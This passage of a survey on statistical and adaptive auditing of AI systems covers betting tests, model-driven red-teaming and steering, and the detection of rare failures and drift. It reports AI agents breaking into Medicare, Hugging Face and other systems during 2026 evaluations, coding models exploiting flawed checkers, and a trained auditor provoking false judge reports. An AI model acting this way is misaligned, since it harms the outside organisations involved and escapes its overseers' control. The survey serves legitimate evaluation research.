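Suppose the threshold is 80% and the evaluator bets on a success rate of 50%. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and a success multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. If the region's success rate is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the evaluator can't expect to gain. If the rate is higher, the evaluator loses on average.

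Under the model's null hypothesis, this is true of every region large enough to count. The evaluator therefore gains no advantage by switching regions, changing the bet or choosing when to stop, as long as each probe is a random draw from the chosen region. A stake that starts at 1 and can't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an evaluator who rejects the hypothesis at 20 raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. In the example, three failures in a row raise the stake to 15.6, and a fourth raises it to 39, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis.

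An evaluator who chooses a bet badly can miss a real failure mode. If a region's success rate is 50%, a bet on 50% typically reaches 20 after about 13 probes. If the rate is 70%, the same bet tends to shrink, even though the region is below the threshold. A bet on 70% would grow in that region, but would typically need more than 100 probes to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the evaluator adjust the bet as results arrive.

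The evaluator can also allow for the time a search needs before it finds anything. Ten early successes reduce the stake in the example to 0.009, after which it takes nine failures in a row to reach 20. If the evaluator instead divides the stake equally among 20 possible starting points for the bet, six failures are enough. However, a search that finds the failing region immediately then also needs six failures instead of four.

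### Why a pass has to wait for the planned budget

If the stake never reaches 20, the evaluator has shown only that there isn't enough evidence of a failure mode. To pass the model, the evaluator must also reject the *auditor's null hypothesis*, which is that this search will settle on a failing region within a planned budget of m probes.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before probe m. A test that may wrongly pass a model 5% of the time has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing one early. Suppose m is 50 and the first 40 probes all succeed. The search may change course after every result, so it might still settle on a failing region at probe 45 or 50.

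From probe m onwards, the evaluator can bet in the other direction. With a threshold of 80% and a bet on 95%, each success multiplies the stake by about 1.19 and each failure by 0.25. It takes 18 successes in a row for the stake to reach 20. With a planned budget of 50, the evaluator could therefore pass the model at probe 67 at the earliest.

Such a pass applies only to the search that was run, and almost any model passes a weak search. The pass supports a claim about the whole model only if the search would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that for searches of this kind the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, but the proof doesn't establish how large a budget is enough.

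They tested the method on questions from GPQA, using one simulated model with no failure mode and others that scored lower in chemistry, particularly on advanced questions. An automated auditor predicted from each question's wording whether the model would fail, updated its predictions after every result, and sampled from the 5% of questions with the worst predicted results. When no prediction was bad enough, it explored questions whose scores might still be low.

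In 100 replicates of each setting, this auditor detected the failure modes far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the faulty models. The betting rule that adjusted its bets and allowed for a late start did best. An auditor given the location of the failure could prove the failure with 15 to 25 observations. No method reported a failure mode in the sound model, but the adaptive auditors needed considerably more observations to pass it than the fixed plans did.

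The second experiment used real results from a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 answers. The system agreed with them on 88% of answers overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With a threshold of 83%, the same betting rule again detected the problem most often. The auditor sampled the inaccurate categories more often even though it didn't know the categories, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between sampling frequency and accuracy.

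Each category supplied 3.6% of the answers, so if a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of them, a single bad category would have been too small to count. An evaluator can lower this minimum to find smaller failure modes, but there are then more regions to search.

### Searches run by language models

The betting test needs a search that finds failures. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) used one language model, the evaluator, to write difficult questions for another, the target. The evaluator read a sample of questions the target had answered, along with the target's reasoning. It then proposed a weakness and wrote a new question to test it. A third model checked whether each question was valid and rejected 40% to 70% of proposals. A check for near-duplicates removed a further 20% to 50%.

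The targets included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. The evaluator model wrote harder questions when it could see which answers were wrong and why than when it saw only a random selection of questions. Its performance improved as the number of examples rose to between 16 and 32. On 30 harmful requests, using earlier successful attacks as examples raised the success rate by 17% over using random examples, and by 40% over an existing attack method. With so few requests, a gain of 17 percentage points would be about five more successes.

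Brown and colleagues also asked 20 people to check 20 of the generated questions on factual accuracy. The majority agreed with the judge on every question, although individual checkers agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The questions are therefore mostly sound, but the target's failure rate was measured on a set that the evaluator model made as difficult as it could.

In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) searched for behaviour that ordinary conversations seldom produce. They extended BLOOM, a program in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the target model's behaviour from 0 to 10. To add pressure, they made the simulated user revise its strategy after each round and made the target more likely to choose words that lead towards the behaviour.

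A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The program calculates each token's probability twice, once normally and once after instructing the same model to misbehave. It then chooses tokens in proportion to

(normal probability) × (probability under the instruction)^β,

where β sets the strength of the pressure. Suppose one token has a normal probability of 50% and another 2%, but the instruction changes these to 1% and 60%. With β = 1, the products are 0.005 and 0.012, so the program chooses the second token 2.4 times as often as the first. It excludes tokens whose normal probability is below a minimum, which keeps the text close to what the target might write unaided.

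Skapars and Manino tested four small open models on eight behaviours, including political bias, dangerous medical advice and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. They used 100 scenarios for each behaviour and gave every method about as much computing time as BLOOM needs to try each scenario eight times and keep the highest score. The new method scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, a single attempt per scenario scored 23.5% on average and the best of eight scored 51%. Revising the user's strategy scored 66%, steering the output alone scored 99.5%, and doing both scored 100%.

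These percentages are average scores from the judge, so 51% doesn't mean that the model encourages self-harm in half of its conversations. The elicited text was about as probable, token by token, as BLOOM's, but that isn't a measure of frequency either. With a typical token probability of 27.5%, a particular 100-token reply has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁶. The frequency of a behaviour depends on the combined probability of all the replies that contain it.

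Skapars and Manino argue that examples of a failure are more useful to developers than an estimate of its rate, because developers can use the examples to diagnose the cause and train the model to avoid the failure. However, an auditor using this method needs the target model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal.

### Rules that an auditor cannot reach

An agent that uses tools can break a rule without any sign of it in the conversation. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find such violations by playing a customer. The target was a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 rules, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. This auditor had 4 billion parameters, compared with the target's 30 billion. It saw only the conversation, but during training it received a reward for violations that other software found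 in the complete record. The reward was halved the second time it found the same violation in a conversation, and further repeats earned nothing.

Each auditor then held 50 new conversations of up to eight turns. The main measure was how many of the 20 rules the target broke at least once. Randomly chosen scenarios exposed one broken rule, an untrained 30-billion-parameter auditor exposed seven, and the best trained auditors appeared to expose 12.

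Some of those violations were not real. A language-model judge had scored four of the rules, and on 208 examples it agreed with human annotators only 40% of the time. Every violation it reported of the confirmation rule was false. In one training run, the auditor learned to provoke these false reports, which rose from 133 to 302. Mishra and colleagues then replaced the judge with fixed checks and compared more auditors.

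| Auditor | Rules broken at least once, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Scripted conversations | 1 |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 7 |
| The same model with examples | 9 |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter model | 11 |
| Scripts written by an expert who knew what triggers each rule | 11 |
| 30-billion-parameter model playing a cooperative customer | 12 |

The cooperative customer found one more broken rule than the trained auditor, because it completed bookings. In the trained auditors' conversations, over 90% of the target's tool calls were flight searches. The target rarely made a booking and never cancelled one, so the rules about those steps were almost untested. In one conversation, the auditor repeatedly asked to book for eight passengers, but the target never called the booking tool, so the check on passenger limits had nothing to examine. An evaluator who sees no violations of such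 a rule has to check whether any probe reached the step where the agent could have broken it.

A high violation count can also be misleading. In the original scoring, one training method produced 1,914 violations per 100 conversations but exposed 11 broken rules, while another produced 836 and exposed 12. Most violations involved three rules that the target could break in almost any reply, such as one about mentioning premium fares.

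The comparison also does not count the training itself, during which the auditor practised on the same target. The auditor exposed eight broken rules when it was run against a different target model without further training. On τ-bench, an existing benchmark for customer-service agents, training raised the number of broken rules exposed from two to three out of ten. The benefit may therefore be small for an evaluator who audits a new system only once.

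### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

After finding a failure, an evaluator may want to know how often it happens in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods for failures that only a few inputs trigger from methods for failures that appear only occasionally in the model's randomly sampled outputs. Random sampling works for both, but a failure that occurs once in a million attempts would take millions of probes to measure.

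*Importance sampling* can need far fewer probes because the evaluator makes the failure more likely and then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose a model begins its reasoning in a certain way once in a million attempts, and half of the attempts that begin this way fail. The evaluator can write this opening for the model, let it continue, observe that half of the runs fail, and conclude that the opening accounts for 0.5 failures per million attempts. As in off-policy evaluation, the evaluator weights each failure by the probability that the model would write the opening, divided by the probability that the evaluator chose it.

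EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, tested this on coding problems with flawed automatic checkers, which a model could exploit instead of solving the problem. The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of such exploits and saved copies during training. They trained another copy of the model to produce exploits without any reasoning, then let it reason and used the first words of its reasoning as openings. They compared the estimates with exploit rates from direct sampling, which used 64 attempts per problem for the early copies.

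| Saved copy | Estimated exploits per million attempts | Measured exploits per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low, and the estimate for copy 76 is impossible because it exceeds one exploit per attempt. The measured rate for the first copy is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty can't explain such a large gap.

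The early estimates were low because the openings made the model plan to cheat from the start, whereas the first exploits seemed accidental. In copy 15, 62.5% of the reasoning that led to exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% in copy 44. The formula is correct on average if the evaluator's openings include every route to failure, but a single estimate can still be far off. If an estimate is 100 times the true value in 1% of audits and zero in the rest, it is correct on average, but an evaluator who performs one audit has a 99% chance of getting zero.

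A low estimate of the failure rate is weak evidence that a failure is rare, but a long run of random probes without a failure still gives an upper limit on that rate.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. From the first few copies, it correctly distinguished six cases in which an exploit's rate later exceeded 10% from ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, because eight of the ten came from models that had not been trained to exploit anything. A rising trend could help an evaluator decide where to send random probes, but its predictive value hasn't been tested on the kind of training that produces unexpected exploits.

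### Detecting a change after release

Developers may update a model after an evaluator has tested it. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to detect such changes. The evaluator gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores both answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each version. The stake is then multiplied by

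(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) ÷ e^ε,

where ε is the amount of change that the evaluator is willing to ignore. If φ gives 0.1 for the old score and −0.1 for the new one, the multiplier is 1.2 with no tolerance, and the stake passes 20 after 17 such prompts. With ε = 0.05 it takes 23. As before, a stake of 20 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered copies of each. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of changes within 2,000 prompts even in the copies closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when the test compared a model with itself. On translation quality, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly all trials after 100 prompts.

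Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes. Suppose 1% of prompts lead to long runs, and an update makes half of those runs fail where none did before. Only one prompt in 200 will show the change. An evaluator could test long runs separately, but would first have to suspect that they had changed.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents PASS, a method for detecting changes in an unknown part of the input space of a model that predicts numbers. PASS sends part of each batch of probes close to inputs where past prediction errors were large. It sends the rest to randomly chosen parts of the input space, with a preference for those it hasn't visited recently. It raises an alarm when a running average of the largest errors, or of their spread,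 passes a limit.

In simulations with 20 probes per step, PASS detected an abrupt change affecting 1% of the input space 39% sooner, on average, than random sampling. When the change was three times the size of the random noise, the best setting took 16 to 19 steps to detect it, depending on the simulated function. When the change was only as large as the noise, it took 105 to 120 steps, or more than 2,000 probes. The researchers had set the alarm so that, with no change, it would go off after 200 steps on average, so an alarm after 110 steps would be far from conclusive.

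Using 20% or 50% of the probes for exploration generally worked better than using 80%, especially for small or weak changes. Some exploration is still necessary to find a change where past errors were small. Pyeon and colleagues prove that PASS never permanently neglects any part of the input space, but it can take a long time to reach some parts. In the simulation with eight input variables, they divided the space into 65,536 cells, so visiting each cell once at ten exploratory probes per step would take more than 6,500 steps.

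They also applied PASS to UK electricity prices, using a model based on the stable market of 2020 to detect the energy crisis of 2022. PASS observed eight of the 48 half-hour periods each day and raised alarms around 9 March and in August, much as full monitoring did. Random sampling with the same budget detected only the August change. The targeted probes also showed that the largest deviations occurred between about 4 and 5 p.m. The test covered one historical episode and used two input variables, the hour and the share of solar power. To use the method on a language model, an evaluator would first have to divide its prompts into regions where errors tend to occur together.

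An evaluator might prefer to approve future updates in advance. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, studied when this is possible. In their setting, the auditor knows which models the owner may switch to and has a random sample of the current model's decisions. The auditor tries to identify the updates that preserve a property such as *statistical parity*, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable decision.

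The longer version of the paper, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), separates two tasks. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one permitted model whose parity matches the current model's as closely as possible. In a strong audit, the auditor identifies every permitted model that preserves the current model's parity. Both are possible with a finite sample if the owner has a finite list of candidate models. A strong audit is impossible if the set of permitted models is so flexible that, for samples of any size, it contains models producing every possible pattern of decisions. For some sets of this kind, even a weak audit is impossible.

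Such a set always contains models that treat both groups equally in the auditor's sample but not in the population, and no finite sample can exclude them all. An earlier approach by Yan and Zhang required the owner to leave the model's decisions on the audited cases unchanged. Ajarra and Basu object that this requires auditing so many cases that the owner could hardly change the model.

The impossibility result applies to approving a whole set of updates in advance. Once the owner has released a particular update, the auditor can test it on a fresh random sample. With 1,000 people from each group, the estimated difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions would be accurate to within about 4.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complex the model is. But the auditor has to pay for a new sample after every update and has to know that an update has occurred.

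## Field studies and incident reports from systems in use

Companies that build on a commercial AI service may not learn that the provider has updated its model. To measure the effect of such updates, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, tested services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. The services recognised sentiment, facial emotion or speech by choosing a label from a fixed list. They predate today's general-purpose models, so the findings are of historical interest, but the study also compared targeted with random checking on paid products.

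### Changes in commercial services, 2020 to 2021

The researchers sent each of 12 labelled datasets to three services. In 12 of the 36 combinations, accuracy on the same data changed by more than one percentage point within the year. Most of these changes were between 1 and 3 points, but Google's speech service changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits, and IBM's lost 7 points on another, partly because it had begun to mistake "four" for "five". The same update could help one customer and harm another. Amazon's sentiment service, for example, improved on three datasets and got worse on a fourth.

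To find out where a service had changed, Chen and colleagues estimated its *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true label receives each predicted label. They divided every dataset into groups by true label and difficulty, using a cheap open-source model to judge the difficulty. Neyman's rule gives the best division of queries among these groups, but it requires the spread of the service's answers in each. To estimate the spreads along the way, their method, MASA, takes two samples from each group and then sends every further query to the group with the highest value of

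(p/n) × (σ + (a/n)^(1/4)),

where p is the group's share of the data, n the number of queries it has received, σ its estimated spread and a a constant, usually 1.

The last term prevents the evaluator from abandoning a group after a few identical answers. If the first two answers in a group agree, its estimated spread is zero, but its value is still 0.42p. A group with 100 queries and a spread of 0.5 has a value of 0.008p, so the next query goes to the first group unless that group is very small.

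Chen and colleagues tested MASA on the 12 combinations that had changed. MASA needed between 1,100 and 10,300 queries to estimate the confusion matrix to within a set error, while random sampling needed between 15,200 and 20,800, so MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer. They calculated these numbers from an upper bound on each method's error, so part of the difference may come from how tight the bounds are. But when they gave both methods the same number of queries and measured the errors directly, MASA was also more accurate in all 12 cases.

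An evaluator of a deployed model would probably save less than Chen and colleagues did. They already had the correct label for every item, so they paid only for queries and could sort the items by label before sending any, but operational logs rarely contain correct answers. The method also needs a fixed list of labels, which a model that writes text or uses tools doesn't have. A customer who only wants to know whether such a model has changed could use a test for behavioural shift instead.

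### Random tax audits as a check on targeted ones

Each year the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects about 15,000 tax returns at random within income groups and examines them almost line by line. Separately, it audits returns that a scoring formula marks as likely to contain large errors. The IRS uses only the random audits to fit part of that formula and to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which it put at $441 billion in 2019.

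Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate the average amount of misreported tax. They replayed the random audits of 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year late. It chose at random for the first two years and then used a model to predict how much extra tax each audit would find. They already knew the result for every return, so they could compare the program's estimate of the average with the true value. They repeated the replay 20 times with different subsets of returns.

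The table shows four of the selection methods. Bias is the average difference between the estimate and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of that difference across the repetitions.

| How the program chose its audits | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
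| Highest predicted amounts, with a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Choosing the cases with the highest predicted amounts found 3.4 times as much tax as choosing at random, but gave the most biased estimate of the average. The estimates varied little between repetitions, so they would have looked reliable to anyone who didn't know the true value. Choosing 10% of the cases at random instead reduced the bias by more than half and cost about 5% of the revenue.

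In *adaptive bin sampling*, the researchers' own method, the program sorts the returns into groups by predicted amount. It then picks a group at random, favouring groups with high predictions, and draws a return at random from that group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, inverse-probability weighting removes the bias. However, the weighted estimate has 2.8 times the variance of one from a random sample, so the program's 600 audits give about the same precision as 216 random ones. Henderson and colleagues report the variance ratio as 1.7, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations. The method found 93% as much tax as the purely targeted method.

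Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 10% for targeted audits with a random share, 15% for random audits and 25% for adaptive bin sampling. The slightly biased estimate from targeted audits was therefore the most accurate on these data. Henderson and colleagues still consider it unacceptable for many public agencies because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. The bias depends on how wrong the model is about the returns it seldom selects, which an agency can measure only by auditing some of those returns at random.

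They also tried giving priority to returns on which the model's predictions were most uncertain. The program then audited more people with high incomes but found no more tax. The model's predictions for those people had larger errors, which further audits did not necessarily reduce. An evaluator who probes wherever a surrogate is most uncertain could make the same mistake if outcomes in that region are hard to predict even with more data.

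In a replay, taxpayers can't change their behaviour when the IRS changes its audits, so the study leaves out the responses that audit games describe. The recorded results also depend on what auditors noticed, and auditors may miss more evasion among people with very high incomes.

Random checks burden the people being checked, and more than half of the random audits in the replay fell on people whose returns needed almost no correction. Critics object to this burden, and the IRS has reduced its random sample and faces pressure to reduce it further. For an AI developer, the similar burden may be a loss of customer privacy, since checking random tasks means reading the work of customers who have given no cause for concern.

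### Checks that produce their own evidence

The random audits give the IRS evidence unaffected by its targeting. Without such evidence, a targeting rule can shape the data that then appears to confirm it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this in software that uses recorded crime to decide where police should patrol. Officers record more incidents where they patrol more, and those records lead the software to send them back to the same areas.

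The simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, the officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the matching district. After finding an incident there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour, which makes future patrols of that district more likely.

If the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Early luck determines the share, and later patrols do not correct it. If a patrol finds an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, almost all patrols eventually go to B. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should ideally be proportional to crime, which would give A 48% and B 52%.

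Ensign and colleagues also used an urn model to simulate two areas of Oakland, California, with police records setting the starting number of balls and estimates of drug use setting the true crime rates. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 57% of officers to the area with more drug use, but the model moved towards sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported, with the same weight as those police discovered, reduced the error, and by the researchers' formula that area would then receive about 60% of patrols. This assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely.

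Their remedy is to discard more of the records from places that police visit often. Suppose A receives 90% of patrols and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. Over 1,000 days, the officer records about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves 9 from each, which matches the districts' equal crime rates. Dividing incidents by patrols also gives the same rate for both districts, 10% (90 out of 900 and 10 out of 100), without discarding any records.

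An evaluator who ranks regions by recorded failures instead of failures per probe can create the same loop. Failures per probe is a reliable measure only while every region keeps receiving probes, and one purpose of the random share is to ensure that they do.

The study proves that the loop occurs in the model and shows it in simulation, but it has no data on what real police forces did. When the researchers ran PredPol, a commercial prediction program, on simulated crime for a year, the patrol shares varied widely between runs. With the corrected records, the shares were still noisy but varied around the right value.

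### What practitioners say they cannot monitor

Comparable field evidence on current AI systems is scarce. For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues collected the views of people who monitor such systems or study how to do so. They began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, which about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended. They then added papers that participants recommended or that earlier papers cited. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by the kind of monitoring they concerned, such as security, compliance or how people interact with a system.

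Compared with the literature, workshop participants focused more on human interaction and less on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human interaction may be underexplored. But the counts reflect what people chose to discuss, so they can't establish which gap causes the most harm.

The report names three gaps that affect every kind of monitoring. Evaluators lack trusted guidelines for methods and tools, and some participants did not know what to measure or what to do after detecting an anomaly. Evaluators can also directly see little of a model's components and data. Finally, organisations have no mature way to share what they learn. Some of the obstacles to sharing are legal, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company is not allowed to pass on without consent.

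Organisations don't know about some of the gaps in their own monitoring. For example, employees who have an approved AI tool may still use a personal account for certain questions, and their employer then has no record of it.

Incident records also have gaps. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria and that no central body receives reports of serious flaws. Participants were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. One complained that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage". An evaluator who used such a database to choose which regions to probe would partly be following journalists' interests, much as the police software follows earlier patrols.

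### Faults that hide other faults

More monitoring does not help if a defect makes every run look equally bad. Boston and colleagues demonstrated this in June 2026 with an AI system that checks financial documents. They created document sets for 120 fictional companies, then made a second version of 100 of these sets with one error in each, such as a wrong total or supplier. The system processed all the sets in 220 runs.

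The system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the stage meant to compare documents received only one at a time. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the researchers could not tell runs with an inserted error from clean ones. A single monitor produced 10,057 of the findings, about 46 in every run, because of the invoice defect.

Until the developer repairs the defects in this system, testing it on more documents with inserted errors would reveal almost nothing about which errors it tends to miss. Boston and colleagues expect a defect to hide this information completely only if the defect affects all documents alike. If a system failed only on long documents, its results on short ones would still be informative.

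They also tested a rule for choosing which findings people should examine, based on a severity level that depends mainly on which monitor raised the finding. The rule sent people 243 findings, or one in every 43. But 220 of those arose because the simulator had counted hidden system files as missing documents. The other 23 came from the system itself, and the paper reports no independent check of whether they pointed to serious faults.

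The rule sent all 10,057 findings from the invoice monitor to automatic tracking because it rated each one as minor, even though the researchers say that structural defects like this one should be repaired first. The smaller workload is therefore weak evidence that people saw the right cases. Having people review a random share of the minor findings would have been an easy safeguard. About 98% of those findings came from the invoice monitor, so even a handful would have exposed the pattern. All of these results come from one deliberately immature system in a simulated setting.

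### Incidents disclosed in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their AI models had accessed outside systems without permission. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was looking for health spending figures as part of an internal evaluation, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the portal held aggregated data and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

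OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August and emailed Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, on 10 September. These dates appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that summarises OpenAI's account and press reports. The Australian government made the breach public on 24 September.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. The National (2026) reported on 23 July that OpenAI had announced this finding earlier in the week.

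Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to a Russian news report in The Insider, *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. Google confirmed this in September.

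All dates in the table are in 2026.

| Incident | What the developer was running | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics | Internal evaluation | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public | 84 days, 98 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Cybersecurity evaluation | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 20–23 July by OpenAI | 3–5 days, 7–12 days |
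| Anthropic: three organisations | Misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Google: three companies | Test of Gemini | May | By September | September | 3–5 months |

All of these incidents happened while developers were testing their own models. Developers choose the tasks in such tests and can record far more of them than of customers' work, yet several incidents remained undisclosed for months. One possible reason is that evaluations usually score whether the agent completed its task. If nobody also checks how the agent reached its answer, a correct answer obtained by breaking into a system counts as a success, and monitoring coverage of unauthorised access is zero.

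In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the access and nearly four more to notify the agency, and the government took another two to make it public. Better monitoring of the agents could have shortened only the first of these delays. Australian government systems had not detected the breach either. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI emailed a public inbox that agency staff checked once a day, and that they read the message on 11 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

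The way OpenAI found the Medicare case resembles the feedback loop in policing. After the Hugging Face incident, the company reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity, and that review uncovered what had happened in June. The search was worthwhile, but it means that a rise in disclosures after July doesn't show that incidents had become more common. The number of incidents that a developer notices is

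number of runs × share of runs with an incident × share of incidents noticed.

If a developer notices three incidents, there may have been only three, or there may have been 300, of which it noticed 1%. A developer that doubles its number of runs will also tend to notice twice as many incidents, even if its models behave as before. Press reports rarely include the number of runs, which an evaluator needs to calculate a rate.

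METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in one evaluation joined the attack. That proportion is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent in another evaluation would do the same, because the agents exchanged messages, so they did not act independently, and because METR investigated this evaluation after an attack had occurred. For estimating how often evaluations lead to attacks, this evaluation is closer to a single observation than to 1,200.

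Incidents that developers have noticed but not yet disclosed are also missing. If every incident took as long to become public as the Medicare breach, by 7 October 2026 nobody outside the companies would know of any that happened after 1 July. Recent months can therefore look safer than they were. The delays in the table may also be shorter than is typical, because incidents with longer delays are less likely to have become public yet.

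The number of known incidents depends on how an incident is defined. Australian ministers first warned that the agent's activity might have affected three other government websites, but Dünya reports that later checks found only normal access to public information there. The Bot Mutiny post still says the agent reached four government systems, which is compatible with one unauthorised entry. A database would record four events if it counted systems reached, but one if it counted unauthorised entries.

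### How developers and governments responded

OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. It had planned to give the Australian agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its review of past activity had already extended monitoring to runs that had finished weeks earlier.

Australia set up a task force to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach and whether their security is adequate. According to Dünya, the prime minister's department leads it, and the signals intelligence agency and AI safety institute take part. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised computer access before writing new ones. US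 Representative Greg Casar had called for regular independent safety tests and compulsory disclosure of security incidents in response to the Hugging Face attack.

Compulsory disclosure could shorten the weeks between a developer discovering an incident and telling the victim, but it would not reveal incidents the developer never noticed. To estimate how many of those exist, a developer could check a random sample of completed runs for unauthorised access, regardless of score. If reviewers able to recognise every case found none in 1,000 runs, the rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A million runs could still include up to about 3,000 incidents.
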